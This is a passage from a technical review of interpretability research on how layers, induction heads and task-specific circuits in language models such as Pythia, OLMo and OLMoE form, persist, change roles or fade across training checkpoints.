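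The two studies agree on the order in which layers settle but not on when. One reason is that a CKA of 0.5 and an identical dictionary are very different standards for calling a layer settled. The dictionary score may also be more sensitive. Leask and colleagues used several scores to match the layers of separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The dictionary score matched layers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. But each activation added to a dictionary affects which ones are added later. A small change in the model could therefore cause a larger change in the dictionary, so a score below 1 may exaggerate how much a layer has changed.

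### Local neighbourhoods and global geometry

When a layer settles also depends on which part of its geometry the researcher measures. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) mainly compares Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, a model of the same size that uses a recurrent mechanism in place of attention. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten other tokens with the most similar vectors in each model and calculated what share of these neighbours the two models had in common.

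By step 5,000 (3.5% of training), Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched those of the fully trained Mamba. A version of CKA that first gives every direction the same variance settled just as quickly, so a few dominant directions cannot explain the result.

The overall shape of the activation space took much longer to settle. Two measures of how evenly the variance is spread across directions stabilised only after about a quarter of training, around step 36,000. A third, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy, first rose and then fell. Global geometry can change while local geometry stays stable, because a direction can take up a growing share of the variance while most tokens keep the same neighbours. The late changes in global geometry need not mean that the layer's content was still changing. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that, in the finished models, the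 transformer's dominant direction did not hold most of the factual information.

The early match between neighbourhoods does not prove that they had stopped changing. At step 5,000, Pythia was about as similar to Mamba, a different architecture, as it was to its own final state. If Pythia had already formed lasting structure peculiar to this run, it should have been more similar to its final state than to Mamba. The structure in place by then seems to be mostly what both kinds of model learn from text. It could persist because the data keep reinforcing it rather than because it formed early.

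### Why lower layers might settle first

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, argue that shallow layers train faster because the training loss has flatter minima with respect to those layers' weights. Moving the weights a little way from a minimum raises the loss only slightly, so the gradient changes less from one step to the next and is a better guide to where the weights should go. Chen and colleagues also find that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, the parts that vary slowly as the input changes. Earlier research had found that networks learn such components first.

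This explains fast learning better than lasting stability. If the loss is flat around a solution, further training can move the weights along the flat directions without raising the loss much. A layer could reach a good solution quickly and then keep drifting around it.

Lower layers may also settle first because of what they have to compute. Morcos and colleagues trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on randomly shuffled ones. Early layers were equally similar across all the networks, but later layers were more similar among the networks trained on correct labels. The researchers suggest that any labelling requires much the same basic detectors. In language models, low layers may similarly handle properties of words that nearly every prediction needs, so the pressure on them would change little during training. Saphra and Lopez's dissolving features show that this explanation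 is incomplete.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that early convergence also correlates with the effective rank of a layer's output weights. Effective rank measures how many dimensions the weights write to in practice, and it is largest when they write to all of them about equally strongly. At every model size, attention layers that kept a high effective rank tended to converge early. For MLPs, the relationship was strong only in the 70-million-parameter model. The researchers stress that this is a correlation and that raising a layer's effective rank might not make it converge sooner.

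Part of the pattern could arise even if all the layers' weights changed at the same rate. An upper layer's activations depend on its own weights and on every layer below it, so changes can accumulate with depth. Suppose that each of 12 layers changes enough between two checkpoints that, given the same inputs, its old and new outputs have a correlation of 0.95. If these reductions multiply through the network, the correlation would be 0.95 for the first layer's outputs and 0.95¹², or about 0.54, for the twelfth's. Real layers do not combine so neatly, but the example shows that similarity scores can fall with depth even if the upper layers do not learn more slowly. To separate a layer's own change from changes in the layers below it, a researcher could feed the same inputs to the layer's early and late versions.

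### Drift, learning rates and the last checkpoint

Every curve that measures similarity to the final checkpoint ends at 1, because its last point compares that checkpoint with itself. A layer that never stopped changing would also show a rising curve, and how fast it rose would depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights.

Suppose that a layer's activations start at zero and that every training step adds a random change, spread evenly over all directions and unrelated to the changes before it. The layer would learn nothing and never settle. If the size of each change is proportional to the learning rate *η*, then with enough tokens the linear CKA between step *t* and the final step *T* comes to

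(*η*₁² + … + *η*ₜ²) / (*η*₁² + … + *η*_T²)

With a constant learning rate, this is the fraction of training completed. Pythia used a cosine schedule, which after a short warm-up lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The second column below is calculated as if there were no warm-up and the rate fell to zero.

| Training completed | CKA with the final step, constant rate | CKA with the final step, cosine schedule |
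|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Pure drift would thus produce a CKA of about 0.5 after 20% of training, roughly what Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured in the two smallest Pythia models. Their average score is therefore no evidence of early settling, although the layers may have been doing more than drifting, since the models were certainly learning by then. The scores of 0.7 and 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model are better evidence because they are well above this baseline.

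The difference between sizes is hard to interpret because the learning rate also varied with size. The peak learning rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00016, about a sixth as much, for the largest model tested. Larger steps leave more random movement on top of what the model has learned, so the small models' slower convergence may be partly due to their higher learning rates.

A falling learning rate cannot by itself explain why the lower layers approach their final state before the upper ones, because all the layers in a run share one schedule. But it is relevant to when they settle, since the learning rate had already dropped to around a third of its peak or less when the first two layers' dictionaries became stable in Leask and colleagues' experiment.

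Experiments on image networks show that the learning-rate schedule can strongly affect when layers settle. In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value after every 30 passes through the data. They represented each layer as a graph linking every image to the few others from which its activations could best be reconstructed, and compared the graphs using CKA. At every cut, the layers jumped towards their final state and accuracy improved. The jumps were smaller in the shallow layers, which were already closer to their final state.

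Saini and colleagues think the learning-rate cuts help the network escape from poor solutions. A simpler possibility is that large steps keep the weights moving around a good solution and smaller steps let them settle into it. In either case, part of each layer's final state formed only once the learning rate fell. Pythia's cosine schedule has no sudden cuts, so any such effect there would be gradual and harder to distinguish from ordinary convergence.

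One way to avoid both problems is to keep the learning rate constant and compare every pair of checkpoints. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* does this with image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Once a layer has settled, its checkpoints should all resemble one another and form a block of high similarity in the grid of comparisons. Such blocks did appear, with fairly sudden changes between them. Several of the changes came when the network began to memorise unusual or mislabelled images, or when it had fitted the whole training set. The boundaries between blocks were sharper with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight.

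Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they may not go through these memorisation phases. Still, the blocks show that a layer can stay much the same for a long time and then change, even at a constant learning rate, so a layer that is stable midway through pretraining may still change later.

In the same study, the first layer of a residual network trained with Adam stayed very close to its random starting state, as measured by CKA. Late in training, it was more similar to a random layer than to its own state at the point where the network generalised best. A researcher who looked only at the high similarity between early and late checkpoints might conclude that the layer had learned quickly, when by this measure it had barely changed. However, linear classifiers trained on the layer at different times disagreed with one another more than expected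 from the CKA values, so the layer did change in ways that mattered for the task but that CKA did not detect.

### How far the pattern holds for transformers

It is reasonable to say that lower layers in transformer language models approach their final state before higher ones. The best evidence is that Diehl Martinez et al. and Leask et al. both found this pattern in Pythia using quite different methods. But the models they studied belong to one family, were trained on the same text with the same type of schedule, and have at most 2.8 billion parameters.

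The bottom-up order may not be a general property of transformers. In the image classifiers described above, the layers of a vision transformer changed in step, while those of the residual network did not. The study attributes this to the transformer's skip connections, which make up the residual stream. The measurement may also contribute. Each block's output in that experiment includes everything the lower blocks have written to the stream, so a large change in a low layer would appear at every later layer at once. Diehl Martinez and colleagues avoided this by measuring only what each block adds. However, Leask and colleagues measured the stream itself and still found the bottom-up order in Pythia, so skip connections do not always hide it.

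The evidence that lower layers settle early in training is much weaker than the evidence that they settle before other layers. In the small Pythia models, the first two layers settled first, but only after about 200 billion tokens by the dictionary measure. A feature that formed in one of those layers at step 2,000 would have had to persist through more than 90,000 further steps of change. The 2.8-billion-parameter model gives more reason to expect early stability, although an average CKA of 0.8 is compatible with many weaker features having appeared and disappeared.

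Even a layer that has stopped changing can acquire a new role, because the layers above it can learn to use its output differently. Freeze training relies on this. The lower layers are fixed, and the network keeps improving because the upper layers learn to use their output better. Something similar happened without freezing in the agreement circuit of Pythia-1B. Most of its number-detecting neurons lasted from step 18,000 to the end of training, but over the whole run, the attention head that carries the number to the verb changed.

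## Induction heads followed through training: formation, survival and loss

Similarity scores describe whole layers, so researchers have to follow a particular mechanism's attention heads to find out what happens to it. They have done this most often for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. These heads form within the first few percent of pretraining, and researchers can detect them at any checkpoint with the same simple test. Studies of induction heads provide evidence about whether components, algorithms and causal use persist.

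### Two heads and a repeated name

Suppose a story contains the name "Dursleys", which the model processes as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" and "urs" appear again later, the model has to predict the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers predict "leys".

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. At the first "leys", the residual stream therefore contains the information that the preceding token was "urs". The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token at the second "urs" and compares it with a key at each earlier position. This query matches the key at the first "leys", which encodes that the preceding token was "urs", so most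 of the head's attention goes there. The head then writes a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes "leys" more likely.

A standard one-layer model does not form this circuit, because nothing at "leys" would yet indicate which token came before it. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so it is not a table of memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues use this generality to define induction heads by how they behave when the model is given a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to that token, so it runs from 0 to 1.

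### The phase change and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

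Induction heads formed in the same window, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. The loss curve has a visible bump there that does not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate. The models' predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel changed in the way an induction head would change them. The models became better at completing later mentions of "Dursleys", and they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

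To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely form at the same time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token. Induction heads then no longer needed a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. The researchers also ablated heads in small models without MLPs and found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the phase change to the end of training.

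The case is weaker for large models, for which there were no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints per run. The models might also have changed in a more general way in that window, such as by learning to combine heads across layers, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

Olsson and colleagues warn that the argument is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. The mechanism could change even though the difference stays at 0.4 nats. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, which probably makes the same lead over that baseline harder to maintain, so other mechanisms may contribute more and more as training goes on.

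### Why the heads appear suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a two-layer network small enough to train many times. The network read two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third picture that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could only solve the task by using the labels given earlier in the sequence. At first it learned only to choose one of those two labels, so its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while. Then induction heads formed and its accuracy reached nearly 100%.

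Singh and colleagues repeated the training while clamping parts of the computation, meaning they supplied the correct intermediate result from the start. They found that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. When they clamped two of these, the network learned the third smoothly, with no plateau.

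A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then increases *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*)*bc*. This quantity is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1, and rises about 90-fold, to 0.9, if *b* and *c* are 1 while *a* is still 0.1. Each part barely reduces the loss while the others are weak, so all three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up.

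The same experiments found redundancy among induction heads, which matters for any later test of persistence. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest reached 98% accuracy on its own, but the other seven together reached about the same. Removing any single head other than the strongest had almost no effect. Ablating a single head can therefore understate its role, as with self-repair.

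In a still simpler setting, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically the order in which the parts of an induction head form. They proved that the weights of their simplified two-layer transformer depend on only 19 numbers throughout training, and experiments showed that three of these make up the induction head. With only those three free to change, the output connection forms first, then the match, and finally the attention to the previous token. The total time for all three to form grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that the inputs are unrelated to one another, conditions far from those of ordinary pretraining.

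### Predicting the date in real text

The most useful result for natural text comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varied the batch size and context length, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference to when induction heads emerged. With *B* sequences per batch and *C* tokens per sequence, the number of training tokens at that point is about

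*N* = 574,000 × *B*⁰·⁶³ × *C*⁰·³⁸

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. For Pythia's batch size and context length, it puts the start of the rise at 0.8 billion tokens, or about step 390. Dates based on fully formed heads are later because they don't mark the start of the rise. When the batch size doubles, the rise starts after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens.

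Longer contexts also reduce the number of training steps needed for induction heads to form, whereas in the proof by Muşat and colleagues they slow formation. Longer stretches of real text probably help because they contain more repeated word pairs and give the model more predictions to learn from at each step. In the synthetic task, a longer context mainly adds distractors.

Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text to control repetition directly. Frequency was how often an earlier token recurred, and reliability was how often it was then followed by the same token as before. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed when reliability was 30% or more, but not when it was 10% or 20%. Ordinary text supplies such repetitions throughout pretraining, so if induction heads last, it may be because the data keep reinforcing them, as with the early structure that Pythia shares with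 Mamba.

Developmental interpretability, which looks for stages in training, places the formation of induction heads in a longer sequence. One of its main methods is to estimate how broad the region of low loss around the current weights is, and to treat turning points in this estimate as boundaries between stages. This method identified five stages in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned longer phrases and began to use position. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the model converged in the fifth.

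This order differs from the one Muşat and colleagues proved, in which attention to the previous token comes last. In real text, knowing the previous token helps predict common phrases even before any induction head exists, but in their task it is useful only for induction. The order in which the parts form evidently depends on what other uses they have.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

Some attention heads do not yet have their final roles after the phase change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models at up to ten checkpoints each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu counted a head as a strong induction head if it gave the correct earlier position at least 50 times as much attention as it gave other positions on average. Pythia had at least three such heads at 6 billion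 training tokens, OLMo at 23 billion, and OLMoE at 20 billion, its first public checkpoint.

The Pythia date is late because Xu's main series has no measurements between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head already had a ratio of 125. The head that ended training as the strongest had a ratio of only 4 at step 512. The main rise in Pythia-1B therefore seems to occur between about 1 and 2 billion tokens, which agrees reasonably well with the formula.

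Xu also followed attention sinks, heads that give most of their attention to the first token regardless of what that token is. Sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, more than ten times as many tokens as the induction heads took to form. In OLMo their share jumped from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints in the series. So most heads in these models took on their final attention pattern long after the induction heads had formed, and some of the early induction heads were among those that changed.

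### In-context learning that fades in small models

The clearest case of an ability that forms and then disappears comes from synthetic data. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled pictures, three of which showed the same character as a ninth picture that the network had to label. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, a character's label never changed during training, so the network could solve the task either by looking up the label in the context or by storing it in its weights.

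Two tests separated the strategies. In the first, the pictures had new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence, so only the context could help. In the second, no picture in the context matched the ninth, so only stored labels could help. Earlier research with this setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, when accuracy on the first test was still rising. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps and found that accuracy on the first test peaked and then disappeared, while accuracy on the second slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout, so it gave no sign of this change.

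They then varied the setup to find out what makes the ability last.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Moderately unequal character frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Extremely unequal frequencies (Zipf exponent 2) | Never appears |
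| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderate penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) | No decline within the time tested |

Only the penalty on large weights stopped the decline, and it left the network with few or no stored labels. When the penalty was too strong, the ability faded again. The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the pictures with token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, although the task was still to label items.

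They attribute the decline to the two strategies competing for room in the residual stream. A wider stream slowed the decline, but it did not consistently help networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve. This suggests that the extra width reduced interference rather than simply strengthening in-context learning. They suggest that networks end up relying on stored labels because attention can never match two items perfectly, so looking up a label would always leave a little loss that memory can remove.

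### The same heads under a different strategy

The 2023 experiments measured behaviour but did not track the heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a two-layer network whose heads they could examine, using two labelled pictures of characters in each context. The network's final strategy was a hybrid. It had learned which label belongs to each character, but could give that label only if it also appeared somewhere in the context, regardless of which picture it was next to.

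One test swaps the labels of the two characters in the context. The network gives the swapped label if it relies on the context and the usual label if it relies on what it learned in training. It gave the swapped label early in training, but always gave the usual one at the end.

The second-layer heads, which had been the induction heads, hardly changed during this reversal. Singh and colleagues showed this by inserting the second layer and output weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints after the initial phase change, each hybrid network behaved almost exactly like the original, even when the original was still using in-context learning. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, which changed the information the second layer received.

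Here the same components persisted and the network still depended on them, but the algorithm changed. A researcher comparing only the second-layer weights would have missed the change, and one testing only the behaviour would probably have concluded that the induction heads were gone.

The two strategies also helped each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if given the second layer from a network that had already moved on to the hybrid strategy. The title's "coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition. But once a network trained only for the hybrid strategy had fully formed it, in-context learning no longer appeared when the researchers switched to data that allowed both.

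This account led to a way of preventing the loss. In the original task, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by putting an exact copy of the query drawing in the context. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like those used in 2023.

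### Heads that move from copying to tasks

In models trained on natural text, some induction heads change function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists ten words, each followed by its opposite, that output would represent something like "give the opposite". To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt record its average output on prompts with correct answers, insert that output into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

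Yin and Steinhardt followed induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, with induction scores comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

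They also ablated heads in 12 finished models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. Removing the strongest induction heads made the models worse at learning a task from ten examples, but much of this damage came from heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads was much more harmful.

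Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Fully trained models thus still use induction heads for some predictions, even if learning a task from examples depends mainly on other heads.

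Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they do the job better. The induction heads may instead keep doing induction while taking on other jobs, which would spread their attention more widely and so lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt argue against this by noting that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores is still very harmful. That result shows these heads matter in the finished model, but not whether the heads that changed had stopped doing induction. Some function-vector heads also had low induction scores throughout training, so a function-vector head doesn't have to start as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest a direct test, which would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

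### Loss and replacement in full pretraining runs

Xu provides the most direct evidence of induction heads losing their function in ordinary pretraining. For each of the three models, Xu compared the earliest and final sets of strong induction heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, the figure was low only because heads joined the set later. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out of the set. The two best induction heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

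The models differed in how much they still depended on these heads at the end of training. In Pythia, three early induction heads became attention sinks. Removing them together at the checkpoint where they first qualified as induction heads lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference. In OLMoE, the two strongest became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Removing one of these at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer did. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is itself a step in induction, so the head was still part of the circuit but had a different role. The standard two-head circuit has no separate head for this step, so OLMoE may have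 another way to make the same prediction.

These results come from one run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate-token heads. The artificial test is also weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the models got 4% to 5% of its items right. Accuracy must have been at least 10% when the early heads formed, because removing them lowered it by 10 percentage points. Xu describes the induction capability as stable, but performance on this test evidently fell. This doesn't necessarily mean induction on real text got worse, because a better-trained model may have learned not to rely on a single repetition among random tokens.

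None of these studies found a language model that lost its induction heads as a group during full-scale pretraining. In Xu's three models, the number of strong induction heads stayed level or fell slightly for the rest of training, which totaled 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens per model. Yin and Steinhardt also saw induction scores level off or decline slightly in Pythia. So individual heads do stop working as induction heads in real pretraining, but in-context learning has been seen to fade completely only in small networks trained on synthetic tasks.

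Natural text has several of the properties that delayed or prevented fading in those networks. It has a large vocabulary with very unequal word frequencies, and a repeated token exactly matches its earlier occurrence. It also contains names and phrases that did not appear in training, so the model could not have stored them in its weights. These are reasons to expect some form of induction to last, but any particular head could still be lost. The evidence on individual heads over complete runs comes from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

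## Circuits for specific tasks followed across checkpoints: lasting algorithms, changing parts

Induction heads are single components that serve many tasks, but most tasks need a chain of different components. To test whether such a chain lasts, researchers choose a task with a clear right answer, find the circuit that solves it at one checkpoint, and repeat the search at others. They can then check separately whether the components persist, whether the algorithm persists, and whether the model still causally relies on them. In the Pythia models, the algorithm has usually persisted even though many of the attention heads that carried it out stopped doing so.

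### Finding a circuit at one checkpoint

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. If Mary gives the drink instead, it should be "John". Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which for the first example is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the model converts scores into probabilities.

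The most direct way to find the circuit is to replace each connection's activation, one at a time, with its activation on the contrasting sentence and measure how far the logit difference falls. That takes at least one run per connection, which is too slow for 154 checkpoints per model. Tigges and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of every connection from a small, fixed number of runs. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, which is how fast the task measure changes with that activation. A gradient taken at a single point can mislead, so EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two inputs. The researchers then kept just enough of the top-ranked connections to meet their 80% performance threshold.

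Path patching measures what one component contributes through another. To test whether a head in layer 6 sends information to a head in layer 8, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence, but gives the layer 6 head its output from a contrasting sentence and holds every head except these two at its original output. The researcher records what the layer 8 head computes, then runs the model on the original sentence again, replacing only the layer 8 head's output with the recorded one. Any fall in the logit difference must come from the layer 6 head's effect on the layer 8 head.

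Yao and colleagues score components by necessity, defined earlier, and sufficiency. Let *G* be the agreement gap on the original sentence, *G*ₛ the gap on its counterpart with the opposite number, and *G*″ the gap on the original sentence when the component takes its activations from the counterpart. Sufficiency is then

(*G* − *G*″) / (*G* − *G*ₛ)

In the finished Pythia-1B, *G* is 3.48 and *G*ₛ is −3.48. Replacing the activations of head L13 H7 (head 7 of layer 13, counting from zero) with those from the counterpart moves the gap to −1.25, so the head's sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%. Replacing its output with an average leaves a gap of 1.15, so its necessity is 67%.

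### An algorithm that outlasts its heads

Tigges and colleagues found circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured performance in models of up to 12 billion. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Models of different sizes mostly learned each task after a similar number of tokens and reached similar performance by the end of training. Only the 70-million-parameter model got markedly worse at a task it had learned, subject-verb agreement.

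The heads behind this steady performance kept changing. At about 4 billion tokens, L4 H6 in Pythia-160M became a name-mover head, which attends to a name and copies it to the output. It abruptly stopped at about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training, and other heads took over. L5 H9 was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as L11 H0 was gaining it.

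To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers first worked out how the finished Pythia-160M solves the IOI task. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use this information to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John", and the name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy-suppression heads also help by lowering the score of the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the IOI circuit, these heads lower the score of the correct name instead.

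For each of the three steps, they used path patching to calculate what share of the effect came from heads of the expected type. For example, if the effects of all heads on the name-mover heads add up to 2.0, and S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of that, the score for that step is 60%. They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without lowering the score.

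They did this at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints in larger models. The scores were stable and generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which name-mover and copy-suppression heads act on the output. No score shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the broad division of labour lasts, but the test could miss several kinds of change:

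- The researchers took the algorithm from the finished model and scored only checkpoints at which all its component types were present. The model could have solved the task differently before then.
- A score of 50% leaves half of a step's effect to heads of other types, whose work could change while their share stays the same.
- One score combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads, which detect a repeated name in a different way. A switch from one to the other would not lower it. The larger Pythia models use duplicate-token heads for this task, and Xu saw induction heads turn into duplicate-token heads in OLMoE.
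- The scores compare attention heads with one another, so they would not show a change inside an MLP.

They also tested the algorithm's stability on only one of the four tasks. For all four, they compared which components belonged to the circuit at different checkpoints, using the same kind of overlap score as Xu. Larger models had more stable circuits, with fewer abrupt changes. But the pronoun circuit changed substantially late in training. The score counts a whole MLP block as one component, so it is not very informative for tasks such as agreement, which depend mainly on MLPs.

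### The agreement circuit, neuron by neuron

Yao and colleagues examined the MLPs in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M, tracking subject-verb agreement over training with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the test pairs right. The median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons active at the subject by attribution score and counted how many of the top neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The table shows this count for Pythia-1B and, for each of the three main heads, the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores.

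| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The neuron counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. Even so, the circuit clearly shrank after the model had learned the task, and most of the remaining neurons had already been in use. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had belonged to the larger set at step 8,000, and most of them lasted to the end. Across the 410M seeds, a median of 85% of the neurons in each seed's smallest set were present at every checkpoint examined after step 8,000.

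The evidence for persistence is weaker in the earliest part of training. Across the ten seeds, 33% to 76% of the neurons needed at step 5,000 had been among the hundreds needed at step 2,000. The lasting core of the circuit therefore seems to form over the first several thousand steps after the model gets the answers right.

Most of these neurons stayed, but the heads that carried their information changed. To find which head a neuron used, Yao and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on the counterpart sentence and measured the effect. They then repeated this while keeping what a given head carried from that position at its original value. If the effect disappeared, it must have passed through that head. At first the neurons in Pythia-1B worked mainly through L15 H7. Later many worked through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most relied on L13 H7.

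The new head, L13 H7, also gets part of its information from the preposition. By the end of training, the preposition contributed about half as much to the head's effect as the subject did, whereas L15 H7 and L15 H2 read the number almost entirely at the subject. Other components must therefore have moved the number to the preposition first. The overall algorithm is still to detect the number, carry it to the end, and choose the verb, but some of the information now goes through the preposition on the way.

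None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. But the most important head stayed the same in four of the ten 410M seeds. In the other six, the new leading head was in an earlier layer three times, a later layer twice, and the same layer once.

Two of those six seeds, 3 and 4, are the runs in which van der Wal and colleagues had seen sudden jumps in training loss. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply at the same points, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 3 needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none of the original 12 among them. Seed 4 went from 35 neurons to 255, and only one of the original 35 remained.

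Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, so a new circuit would be expected. But all the neurons in seed 3's earlier core set were also replaced, and its agreement performance did not suffer. Loss spikes can therefore undo a circuit that had been stable for tens of thousands of steps, and a behavioural test may not detect the change. With only two such runs, it is unclear how often this happens or how large the spike must be.

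### Equal accuracy with one head or five

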